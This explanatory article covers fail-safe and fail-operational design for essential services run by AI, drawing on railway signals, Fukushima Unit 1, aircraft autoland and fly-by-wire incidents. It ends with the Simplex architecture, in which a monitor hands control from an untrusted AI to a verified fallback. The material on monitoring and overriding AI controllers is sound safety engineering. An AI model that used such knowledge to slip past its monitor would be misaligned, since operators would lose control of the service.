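# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for essential services run by AI

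## What fail-safe and fail-operational mean

Fail-safe and fail-operational design are two ways to prepare a machine or service for the failure of one of its parts. After a given fault, a fail-safe system stops its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-operational system continues to perform its full function safely despite the fault. Engineers use both in railways, aircraft, power stations and cars. The same choice arises in water treatment, medicine supply and electricity grids when an AI takes over decisions that human operators or simpler control programs used to make. Someone has to decide in advance what the service will do if the AI fails or is removed.

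The textbook example of fail-safe design is the railway signal. Current flows through the signal's control circuit as long as the line ahead is clear. If a wire breaks or a battery runs flat, the current stops and the signal changes to "stop". Signal engineers call this the closed circuit principle, and it is law in the United States. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Rules and Instructions* (2012) requires it for nearly every control circuit that affects the safety of trains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Principle, closed circuit* (1968) defines it as the use of a normally live circuit whose interruption puts the controlled function in its most restrictive condition. The Code's *Signal control circuits; requirements* (1968) requires a signal to show its most restrictive display when its control circuit is dead, just as it must when a train is on the track or a switch is wrongly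 set. Passengers lose time, but trains stopped at red signals are about as safe as trains can be.

An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state that it can enter by switching off its flight-control computers. It can stop safely only on the ground, and the crew can get it there only if control keeps working. This difference comes from what the computers control, since the computers themselves may be much like those in the signal box.

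### A test for each combination of faults

Engineers have not always agreed on what these terms mean. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many papers on automated driving used them without definitions, and that the published definitions conflicted. Some writers called a system fail-operational if it kept a core function running just long enough to reach a safe stop. Others reserved the term for systems that continue at full function without stopping. The taxonomy uses the stricter definition and calls reduced operation fail-degraded.

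It works as a test. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all distinct faults that can occur in a system, and let $f$ be any combination of them, from no fault at all to several at once. For each $f$ the engineer asks whether a fault is present, whether the system can keep a safe state, whether it still delivers its specified function, and how well it does so. A safe state is simply a condition in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not it is working. The answers about safety and function go into one number, the operability $o(f)$:

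- $o(f) = 1$ if the system is in a safe state and delivers its function;
- $o(f) = 0$ if it is in a safe state but does not deliver its function;
- $o(f) = -1$ otherwise.

When $o(f) = 1$, the engineer compares the available performance $p_a(f)$ with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ that a fault-free system should reach. Five regimes follow.

| Regime | Fault present? | Operability | Performance | Example |
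|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | At least nominal | A healthy car |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | At least nominal | Steering with a full-strength spare motor |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | Below nominal | An engine's "limp home" mode, at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Function has stopped | A signal stuck at red |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Does not matter | An aircraft with no working controls |

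The definition rules out only "unreasonable" risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk, as long as it is below an accepted threshold. The car-safety standard behind the taxonomy also counts only injury to people as harm, not damage to property. Stolte and colleagues add that nobody can judge a safe state by looking at the failed system alone, because the systems around it may have to adapt. A driverless car that has pulled over (engineers call this a minimal risk condition) can still be a hazard to the traffic behind it. This matters even more for a utility. A waterworks with its pumps off is harmless to anyone standing next to it, so an engineer who considers only the risk on site will judge it safe nearly every time, even though the shutdown endangers the people who have lost their water.

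Under the test, a regime applies to a system only for a stated set of faults. Car engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a "fail-operational" label earned on that assumption doesn't cover two faults occurring together. Even within the assumed range, a single combination that the system cannot handle makes the label false for the whole system. The number of combinations also grows very fast. Twenty distinct faults have $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million, so when someone claims that a system is fail-safe without naming the faults, usually nobody has checked the claim.

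Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at the signalling company Thales, describe a railway control computer that can run with two or three parallel channels. With two, a disagreement reveals that one channel is faulty but not which one, so the computer can detect the fault but cannot keep running despite it. With three, the computer follows the two that agree, and the trains keep moving. The engineers rate the two arrangements as equally safe; the third channel increases availability. In the taxonomy's terms, when one channel is faulty, the two-channel arrangement is fail-safe and the three-channel one is fail-operational. Neither label holds if two channels go wrong in the same way at the same moment, since they would then agree on a wrong answer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that everybody had treated as independent.

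The taxonomy also separates the behaviour of a part from the behaviour of the whole. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link from the steering wheel. Two electric motors, A and B, move the same steering rack. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism shuts it down so that it applies no torque. Motor A on its own is fail-safe, because it has stopped working and is in a defined, harmless condition. The classification of the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of that range, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply even that much, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A shut down as its designers intended.

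A second example in the same paper, an automated car, shows the reverse. Even if its main driving software fails in an unsafe way, the car as a whole can still be fail-safe if a separate emergency system takes over and stops it. But the component that chooses between the main software and the emergency system must itself be fail-operational, or nothing can switch the emergency system on. The same condition applies to any fallback controller, the simpler automatic system or human crew that takes over when an AI stops.

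Stolte and colleagues acknowledge limits to the scheme. It rests on a harmonisation of earlier definitions, and nobody had yet tried it in the series development of a safety-critical product. They also wonder whether engineers can sort faults in real, complex systems into separate items. That doubt probably applies more to AI than to motors, because a motor winding is either broken or intact, while a learned model can be slightly wrong, or wrong only on rainy days.

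### Where the AI sits in a utility

An automated utility has layers, and the effect of losing one depends on which layer it is. In a waterworks that adds chlorine to kill germs, for example, the bottom layer consists of field devices: the dosing pump, the valves and the sensor that measures chlorine in the water. Above them, a local controller, which is a conventional industrial computer on site, compares the sensor's reading with a target, called a setpoint, and speeds up or slows down the pump. A supervisory system above the local controllers gathers readings from the whole works, displays them to the operators and passes new setpoints down. In the arrangement that matters most here, the AI sits above the supervisory system and chooses the setpoints. It might raise the chlorine dose when it predicts dirty river water after a storm.

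If this works loses its AI, the pump keeps running. The local controller holds the last setpoint it received, so the water stays properly dosed for as long as that setpoint suits the river. If a storm arrives and nobody raises the setpoint, the dose will be too low. Losing the supervisory system is worse, because operators can no longer see the works or adjust it from the control room, though the local loop still runs. Without the local controller, nothing matches the dose to the measurement. If the pump fails, no chlorine reaches the water, even if every other layer is working.

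So an AI that only picks setpoints can fail completely and leave the service fail-degraded, at least for a while. Designers remove this protection if they let the AI drive the pumps directly, or retire the old controllers because the AI performs better, since losing the AI then means losing control. A single cause can also disable several layers at once if they share a power supply or a network connection.

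A device's default is what it does when no valid command reaches it. A valve can close, open or stay where it is. A controller can hold the last value or switch to a preset schedule. Somebody chooses these defaults years before a fault, often for one device at a time and usually with one danger in mind.

### Three ways to lose the AI

The AI may stop because a server crashes or a cable breaks. This is the easiest loss to handle because it is easy to detect. Control engineers commonly fit a watchdog, a timer that triggers the default when a regular signal from the computer above it fails to arrive.

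The AI may instead keep running and give wrong outputs. The watchdog cannot help then, because commands still arrive on time and in the right format, so the default never takes effect. Limits in the local controller can block an extreme command, such as a chlorine dose ten times the normal one, but not a dose that is plausible and wrong. A second, independent calculation will expose a disagreement, but the operator, like the two-channel railway computer, can then tell only that something is wrong, not what. Fail-silent components are appealing because they produce no output after a given fault, and so cannot produce a wrong one. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their taxonomy, partly because it overlaps with fail-safe and partly because silence from a component that normally never stops is itself information. That information is useful when a watchdog monitors an AI, because a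 stoppage is easy to detect and a wrong output is hard to detect, but something must first recognise the wrong output for the AI to fall silent.

Withdrawal is the deliberate removal of a working AI by its provider, its operator or a government, as in the suspension of two AI models in June 2026. Because the AI was working, its last setpoints are no more suspect than they were the day before. But withdrawal can be the hardest of the three to plan for, because engineers on site cannot fix it and it lasts until whoever ordered it reverses the decision. It can also happen on the same day to every utility that uses the model, which makes it a common-cause failure across works that share no pipe or cable. The car standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. A component-by-component list of such faults will tend to miss a government order to withdraw the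 AI.

### Time to take over, and when to stop

Two comparisons help in judging any of these losses. One concerns time. The grace period is the time between the loss of the controller and the first serious harm if nobody acts. The takeover time is what it takes to notice the loss and bring a working substitute into control. The service gets through only if

$$T_{notice} + T_{switch} < T_{grace}.$$

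For an aircraft close to the ground, the grace period may be a second or two, so any substitute must already be running. A town with a full reservoir may have many hours. The time taken to detect the failure counts against the grace period too. A fallback crew that can start the pumps by hand in ten minutes is of little use if the control room takes half a day to learn that the pumps have stopped.

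The other comparison concerns harm, and asks whether stopping is the right default at all. As an illustrative rule (a way of laying out the argument, not a formula from a safety standard), stopping is the better default only where

$$H_{stop}(d) < p \times H_{wrong}.$$

Here $H_{stop}(d)$ is the harm done by an outage of length $d$, $p$ is the chance that continued control would be wrong, and $H_{wrong}$ is the harm that wrong control would do. "Continued control" can mean the AI itself, a fallback controller or a frozen setpoint, and each has its own $p$.

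An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose a town's storage tank covers six hours without fresh supply, and each hour after that causes 10 units of harm. Suppose also that continued control has a 2% chance of producing badly treated water, which would cause 1,000 units of harm. Continuing then has an expected harm of 20 units, so stopping is better for any outage shorter than eight hours. If the sensors have begun to contradict each other and the chance of error is 20%, the break-even point is 26 hours. If a well-tested fallback has taken over and the chance is only 0.1%, the break-even point is six hours and six minutes. The tank's six hours are a grace period, during which stopping causes no harm.

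A railway signal passes this test easily, because the harm from a halted train grows slowly and a collision is terrible, while a flight-control computer fails it at once. Utilities fall somewhere in between. For them, the answer often depends on how long the outage lasts, which whoever sets the default can't know in advance. The chance of error is no easier to estimate. The test also adds together harms that fall on different people, and it compares only two options, though a fail-degraded service, such as water supplied with a notice to boil it, is often better than both.

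### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan involved no AI, but it shows what happens when a safe default meets a combination of faults nobody designed it for. When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, Unit 1, one of three reactors then running, shut down automatically as control rods went into the core and stopped the chain reaction. This fail-safe part of the design worked. But a reactor core still produces heat after the chain reaction ends, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. This decay heat cannot be switched off, so the cooling had to keep working after the chain reaction stopped.

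The normal route for removing heat had already closed. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, the valves on the main steam lines shut two minutes after the earthquake because they close by default when outside power fails. Unit 1 then relied on its two isolation condensers, in which steam from the reactor passes through tanks of water, condenses and runs back by natural circulation, without a pump. Such a system holds enough water for about eight hours before someone has to refill it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*. Both condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor faster than the procedures allowed, so the operators shut one off and opened and closed the other to slow the cooling.

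The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded the diesel generators and power panels. Unit 1 lost both the alternating current (AC) for heavy equipment and the direct current (DC) for instruments and controls. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an official US study by the National Research Council, explains that the logic circuit governing the condensers' valves ran on DC power. When that power failed, the circuit responded as it would to a broken pipe in the condenser system and signalled all four of the condenser's valves to close. Closing them makes sense if a pipe has broken, because an open valve would let the reactor's coolant escape. The railway signal is designed in the same way, so that a dead wire has the same effect as a train on the line. However, a reactor that has just shut down still needs cooling, whereas a stopped train needs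 nothing further. The study calls the shutdown of the condenser an unanticipated side effect of the failsafe logic.

Each valve needed 20 to 30 seconds of power to close, so how far it closed depended on which of three electrical circuits failed first. The two valves inside the reactor's containment mattered most, because no one could reach them and only AC power could reopen them. They seem to have had power for long enough to close most of the way. The Science Council of Japan (2017) likewise estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later found that the water in one condenser tank had dropped to 65% from its usual 80%. According to Modern Power Systems, TEPCO concluded that the valves had not shut fully. Any cooling that got through was far too little, and the exact position of the inner valves will remain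 uncertain until someone can inspect them.

Without working instruments, the operators at first assumed that the condenser was running. When some DC power returned at around 18:00, they could see that two of the outer valves were closed. At 18:18 they opened them, heard and saw steam, and told the plant's emergency centre that the condenser was working. Seven minutes later they closed one of the valves again, for reasons that remain unclear, and did not tell the centre. By about 18:30 the control room understood that the condenser had failed. The emergency centre, which was running the response for the whole site, did not fully understand this until 23:50. During that time, the control room's request for batteries went unanswered for several hours. It needed them to lower the reactor's pressure so that fire pumps could force water in.

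In simulations, the water level fell below the top of the fuel two and a half to three hours after the earthquake, which gave the crew a grace period of roughly two hours after the power failed. Operators in the control room took three hours to notice the loss of cooling, and staff in the emergency centre took more than eight, so the deadline had passed before the question of a substitute arose. Fresh water began to flow into the reactor at 05:46 the next morning, about fourteen hours after the loss of power, when the fuel was already damaged. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the upper part of the building that afternoon.

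Under the stop-or-continue rule, closing the valves made sense for the danger the designers had in mind, a broken pipe at a plant that still had power and other means of cooling. In the actual accident, the plant had lost every power source and had no other cooling available. Closing the valves was then fail-unsafe, because stopping the cooling led to a meltdown within hours.

Designing the valves to stay as they were would not have been reliably safer, because the result would depend on the position they were in. In unit 2, next door, the main emergency cooling system was a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, and its valves stayed in position when the power failed. The operators happened to have started the system just before, so the valves stayed open and the pump ran for almost three days with nobody able to monitor or control it. The emergency centre was also dealing with units 1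 and 3, and after the pump stopped on 14 March, replacement water reached the reactor too late to prevent damage to the core. In unit 1, the operators had closed a valve on the second condenser before the wave came. It stayed shut when the power failed, and they could not open it again.

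## Aircraft: automatic landing and electronic flight control

The condenser valves at Fukushima had a single default, fixed long before the accident, that suited only one kind of emergency. An airliner that lands itself in fog has two defaults and switches from one to the other about fifteen seconds before touchdown. Its designers also chose the defaults in advance, but they considered how the right response would change with the situation.

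### Landing in fog

In most weather, pilots land by looking at the runway. In the thickest fog, which regulators class as Category III, they may not see it until they are below 100 feet, or may not see it at all, so the autopilot flies the landing by following radio signals from the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* explains how manufacturers can get such equipment approved.

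When a fail-passive landing system fails, it causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's path or attitude. The autopilot disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim, or balanced, so it doesn't lurch when the pilot takes the controls. This is close to what the previous section called fail-silent. A fail-operational landing system can still complete the landing if any single component fails after a designated point on the approach.

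That point is usually the alert height. The crew abandons the approach if part of the redundant equipment fails above it, but the landing continues if the failure happens below it. The FAA counts the risk of failure from 200 feet down for a fail-operational system, so 200 feet will serve as the alert height here. An airliner flying at 140 knots down the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet every second, so it is about 80 seconds from the runway at 1,000 feet and 16 seconds away at 200 feet.

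Suppose two autopilots, A and B, are both flying the approach, and A fails at 1,000 feet. B could very probably land the aircraft, but it no longer has a backup, so the system has dropped from fail-operational to fail-passive. The system alerts the crew, who climb away, which pilots call a go-around. They then decide whether to try again or fly to an airport with clearer weather, either of which takes extra fuel and time.

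If autopilot A fails at 150 feet, autopilot B continues and lands the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance, the system should suppress the alert that it would have given a minute earlier. Airbus aircraft work similarly, according to a manual that pilots quote in a forum thread, *FCOM 4 APPROACH*. The computer freezes the aircraft's landing category below 200 feet, so a later failure does not change it. The aircraft must still be able to go around from any height, but if it is very low, its wheels may touch the runway before it climbs. Continuing the landing instead means relying on one healthy autopilot for a few seconds. If that autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), the chance that it fails in any given 16 seconds is about 4 in 10 million.

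If B also fails, at 80 feet, a warning sounds at once and the pilot has to land or climb away by hand. The guidance limits this total loss below 200 feet to one in 10 million landings, and a total loss without a warning to one in a billion.

The stop-or-continue rule from the previous section explains the change. The fault and the spare are the same at both heights, but near the ground stopping does more harm and continued control has less time to go wrong. The engineers have already worked this out, so the crew does not have to at 150 feet. Similar reasoning should apply to a waterworks, which resembles the aircraft at 1,000 feet when its storage tank is full. Stopping becomes more dangerous as the tank drains, so a default that never changes is likely to be wrong either when the tank is full or when it is nearly empty.

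Some aircraft pair a fail-passive autopilot with a head-up display, a transparent screen showing guidance that lets the pilot finish the landing by hand. The FAA warns that two fail-passive systems do not necessarily make a fail-operational one. The manufacturer has to show that each system is reliable by itself, so a very reliable autopilot cannot make up for an unreliable display. It also has to show that a pilot with a realistic reaction time can take over and land, even when the view outside disagrees with the instruments. Few utilities that name their staff as the fallback for an automated system could produce a similar demonstration.

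### Electronic flight control

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) reports that automatic landing on civil airliners is typically "single fail-operational", meaning it keeps working after any one fault, while fly-by-wire is typically "double fail-operational" and keeps working after a second. The extra margin makes sense because fly-by-wire has to work from take-off to landing, whereas an automatic landing takes minutes and the crew can abandon it for most of that time.

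Three channels and a vote aren't enough to survive two faults. After one channel fails, comparing the other two can reveal a disagreement but not which one is right, as with the two-channel railway computer. Boeing and Airbus addressed this problem in different ways. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes built on chips from different makers. The lanes check one another, and the system selects the middle value of the three computers' outputs, so a single wildly wrong value has no effect.

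Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 has a command unit, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring unit, which repeats the calculation using different software. If their results differ, the computer shuts itself off and another takes over. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) normally control the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, with one active and the other on standby. If both fail, computers of another type take over, with different processors from a different manufacturer.

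This variety is expensive because each design needs its own development and maintenance. It is meant to protect against common-cause failures, which aviation engineers usually call common-mode failures. Hitt and Mulcare describe these as the dominant threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of physical hardware failures.

As faults accumulate, an Airbus steps down through modes called laws. In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it too steeply. In alternate law, most of these protections disappear or weaken. In direct law, the control surfaces simply follow the pilot's stick. If every flight computer fails, the A320's crew can still hold the aircraft steady with the pedals and a trim wheel, which have mechanical links, while they try to get a computer working again. The aircraft is fail-operational for the first few faults and fail-degraded after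 that. Each step down leaves the pilots with more to do and less protection, usually just after something has gone wrong.

### One in a billion

For large airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as a probability of one in a billion or less per flight hour, or per event such as a landing. Certification rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the aircraft's manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The second rule protects against mistakes in the calculation.

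Regulators based the target on rough estimates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The resulting target of one per billion flight hours applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

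No single computer comes close to it, so manufacturers combine several. Suppose that a channel has a probability $p$ of failing during a flight hour, and that the system follows whichever two of three channels agree. The vote fails if two or more channels fail. When the failures are independent, the probability of this is

$$P = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the answer is about 0.000003, so the three channels together are more than 300 times as reliable as any one of them.

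Now suppose that 5% of channel failures have a cause that disables all three channels together, such as a software error or a shared power supply. This adds $0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005$, about seventeen times the original result. Adding more channels does not help:

| Arrangement | Failure probability, all faults independent | Failure probability, 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.001 | 0.001 |
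| Two must agree out of three | 0.000003 | 0.00005 |
| Three must agree out of five | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

The two extra channels in the last row improve the result 300-fold if the faults are independent, but make almost no difference if 5% of them share a common cause. To bring the common-cause part down to 0.000003, engineers would have to cut its share of failures from 5% to 0.3%. The 5% is an assumption, and in a real system this share is usually the hardest number to estimate. Every figure in the table is still far above one in a billion.

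### Three failures in service

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it pitched sharply nose-down. It did so again a few minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Two of the aircraft's three units for measuring its motion and the air around it were working properly, but the third had begun to send brief bursts of wrong data, including false values for the angle at which the wings met the air.

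The flight computers could compare all three units, and when one gave a wild value, they ignored it and used the last good reading for 1.2 seconds. But if another burst was in progress when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the false value. They then calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and pushed the nose down. As with the condenser at Fukushima, a protective function caused the harm by responding to a danger that was not there. Australian investigators found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister, the A340. Having three units didn't help, because the flight computers all used the same flawed method to compare them.

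Air France flight 447, also an A330, was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. It had three, but all were the same design and passed through the same cloud. With no reliable airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. By then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

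French investigators found that the two co-pilots of flight 447 had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. The pilots noticed the loss of the autopilot at once and had their hands on the controls within seconds. But takeover time, as defined in the previous section, lasts until a working substitute is in control, and that never happened on this flight. The design assumed that a human crew could take over at any moment, including at night, in turbulence and with confusing instruments. Crews who seldom fly by hand also lose some of the skill, so a very reliable autopilot can make the crew a less capable fallback.

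The most recent case was on 30 October 2025, when JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US accident investigations. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the dive probably happened while one ELAC was handing over to the other. If so, the changeover to the spare may have contributed to the dive.

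Airbus told airlines on 28 November, in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), that the ELAC B computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions did not have this weakness, which EASA, the European regulator, attributes to a software update. A database account published before US investigators had finished their work lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor.

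An elevator that moves far enough can break the aircraft before a backup takes over, so the A320's other, differently designed flight-control computers did not remove this danger. Both ELACs on an affected aircraft also ran the same software, so Airbus had airlines change both.

The remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+, which Airbus estimated would take three hours' labour per aircraft. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced an emergency order of November 2025, still requires airlines to make the change before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December, according to Airbus (2025). ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that some older aircraft needed replacement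 hardware.

This in effect withdrew a program from thousands of aircraft in one weekend. It was manageable because an aircraft on the ground is in a safe state, so regulators could order airlines to stop flying first and make repairs afterwards. The airlines also had an approved earlier version to go back to. A water company that has to remove an AI overnight has no safe state equivalent to a grounded aircraft, so it has an even greater need for an older controller that still works and that its staff can reinstall.

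### What testing can establish

The Qantas flaw stayed hidden through 28 million flight hours. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli had explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why this should be expected. They point out that software doesn't wear out. Its errors are there from the first day, and it fails when an input exposes one. Measuring how often that happens requires running the program and waiting for it to fail.

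For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. One copy of the system would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years, and a single failure would still be weak statistical evidence.

Programmers can fix errors as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But the rarer an error is, the longer it takes to appear, and finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years.

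Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second, the formula for two-out-of-three voting gives about one failure in 100 million hours. That figure holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system would have. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

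There is evidence that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI models with similar training can share errors too. Butler and Finelli caution that researchers can observe joint failures only in fairly unreliable programs, so such experiments can never prove that highly reliable versions fail independently.

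The argument is strongest for fast systems. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, while an AI that picks a chlorine setpoint might make one decision an hour. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 32 years of testing for the same target, which engineers could divide among many machines. A target a thousand times looser would take about 12 days. A utility may therefore have enough computing time to test its AI. It is harder to know the right answer to each test and to choose tests that resemble the conditions the works will meet, including a flood unlike any in its records.

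Other specialists broadly agree about the difficulty, but not that it applies in every case. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

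Aviation certifiers generally require a disciplined development process for software rather than a failure probability. The process is strictest for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and engineers must trace each requirement through to the code and the tests. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore rests on calculations about hardware and a judgement that the programmers were careful enough. The safety record of airliners suggests that this judgement has usually been sound, but the L104 update shows that it can be wrong even for a mature computer in a very large fleet.

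A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than programmers' rules, fits this process badly. No requirement corresponds to a particular number inside a neural network, so there is little to trace. Retraining produces a new program, and the old program's operating hours provide little evidence about the new one. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing life-critical systems so that they can be analysed mathematically, with few interacting components that fail in simple ways. A large neural network is close to the opposite. It is much easier to prove that a small program will never let the chlorine dose leave a fixed range than to prove that a learned model will always choose the right dose within it.

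## A learned controller with a simple backup

If engineers cannot prove that a learned model will always choose well, they can still try to make its bad choices harmless. The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to do this. An untrusted, high-performance controller, such as an AI, runs the plant most of the time, and a simple, verified controller serves as the backup. A monitor switches control to the backup before the AI can push the plant into a state that the backup could not rescue. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, the broader name for methods that supervise an untrusted controller while it works.

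Engineers first used Simplex to try out new control software on running systems. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have verified the slow program but not the fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and a small checker then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains, and it usually arrives quickly.

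A waterworks is harder to protect this way, because no checker can confirm that a chlorine setpoint is the right one. Sha's monitor instead predicts the state that a command would put the plant in, and rejects the command if the fallback could not control the plant safely from that state. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing wrote for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the older control laws can keep it stable.

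Engineers then have much less to prove. They have to show that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the fallback or the monitor, that both always run on time, and that they keep working through the other faults on the engineers' list. They can retrain the AI without repeating that work, which avoids much of the certification problem described in the previous section. But they also have to know exactly how far the AI can push the system before it is too late for the fallback to keep it safe.

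### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use the example of a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a_{max}$, the rover's stopping distance is $v^2/(2a_{max})$. At 0.8 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², that is 0.2 metres. The rover is in the recoverable region if the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

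For the general definition, let $s$ be the state of the plant, $f(s,a)$ the state that follows after a command $a$, $\beta(s)$ the command that the fallback would give, and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set of states that satisfies

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \Rightarrow f(s,\beta(s)) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset.$$

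The region $\mathcal{R}$ contains no unsafe state, and a plant that starts inside it stays inside for as long as the fallback is in control. The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the AI's next command would take the plant out of $\mathcal{R}$, because once the plant is outside, the fallback may be unable to keep it safe, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a rover driving at full speed towards a wall 10 centimetres away has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

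A water tank shows how to set the switching point. Suppose that a tank overflows at 4.0 metres and that the level can rise by at most 0.02 metres per minute. Detecting the problem and stopping the pump take 7 minutes in total, during which the level can rise by 0.14 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at

$$4.0 - (0.02 \times 7) = 3.86 \text{ metres}.$$

If it waits until 3.90 metres, the tank overflows after five minutes and the pump stops two minutes later. Phan and colleagues describe the same method in general form. They shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant can move before the next check.

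The switching point is only right if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If a second pump can double the rate of rise, the switching point drops to 3.72 metres. If the level sensor may read 3 centimetres too low, the engineer has to lower the switching point by another 3 centimetres. A sensor stuck at 3.5 metres makes the whole arrangement fail, because the monitor and the fallback both rely on it.

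The fallback in this example only stops the pump, which is enough to prevent an overflow. Suppose the tank also supplies a town, and the pressure becomes too low when the level falls below 1.0 metre. With the pump off, customers will eventually drain the tank from any starting level, so this fallback has no recoverable region if an empty tank counts as unsafe. The town needs a fallback that can also start a pump. If the level falls by 0.01 metres per minute and a standby pump takes 20 minutes to start, the monitor has to switch to the fallback when the level falls to 1.2 metres. So Simplex can be fail-safe or fail-degraded, depending on what the fallback can do, and an essential service usually needs a fallback that can keep it running.

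### Tests on neural networks and robots

In early versions of Simplex, the fallback stayed in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. Phan and colleagues added a way to return control automatically and to retrain a neural network on its own rejected commands. They ran a simulated rover through a field of 12 obstacles from 10,000 random starting points, and the monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of the runs. They then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. In 100 runs before retraining, it gave a command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. After retraining, it did so in 8 runs, and the number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

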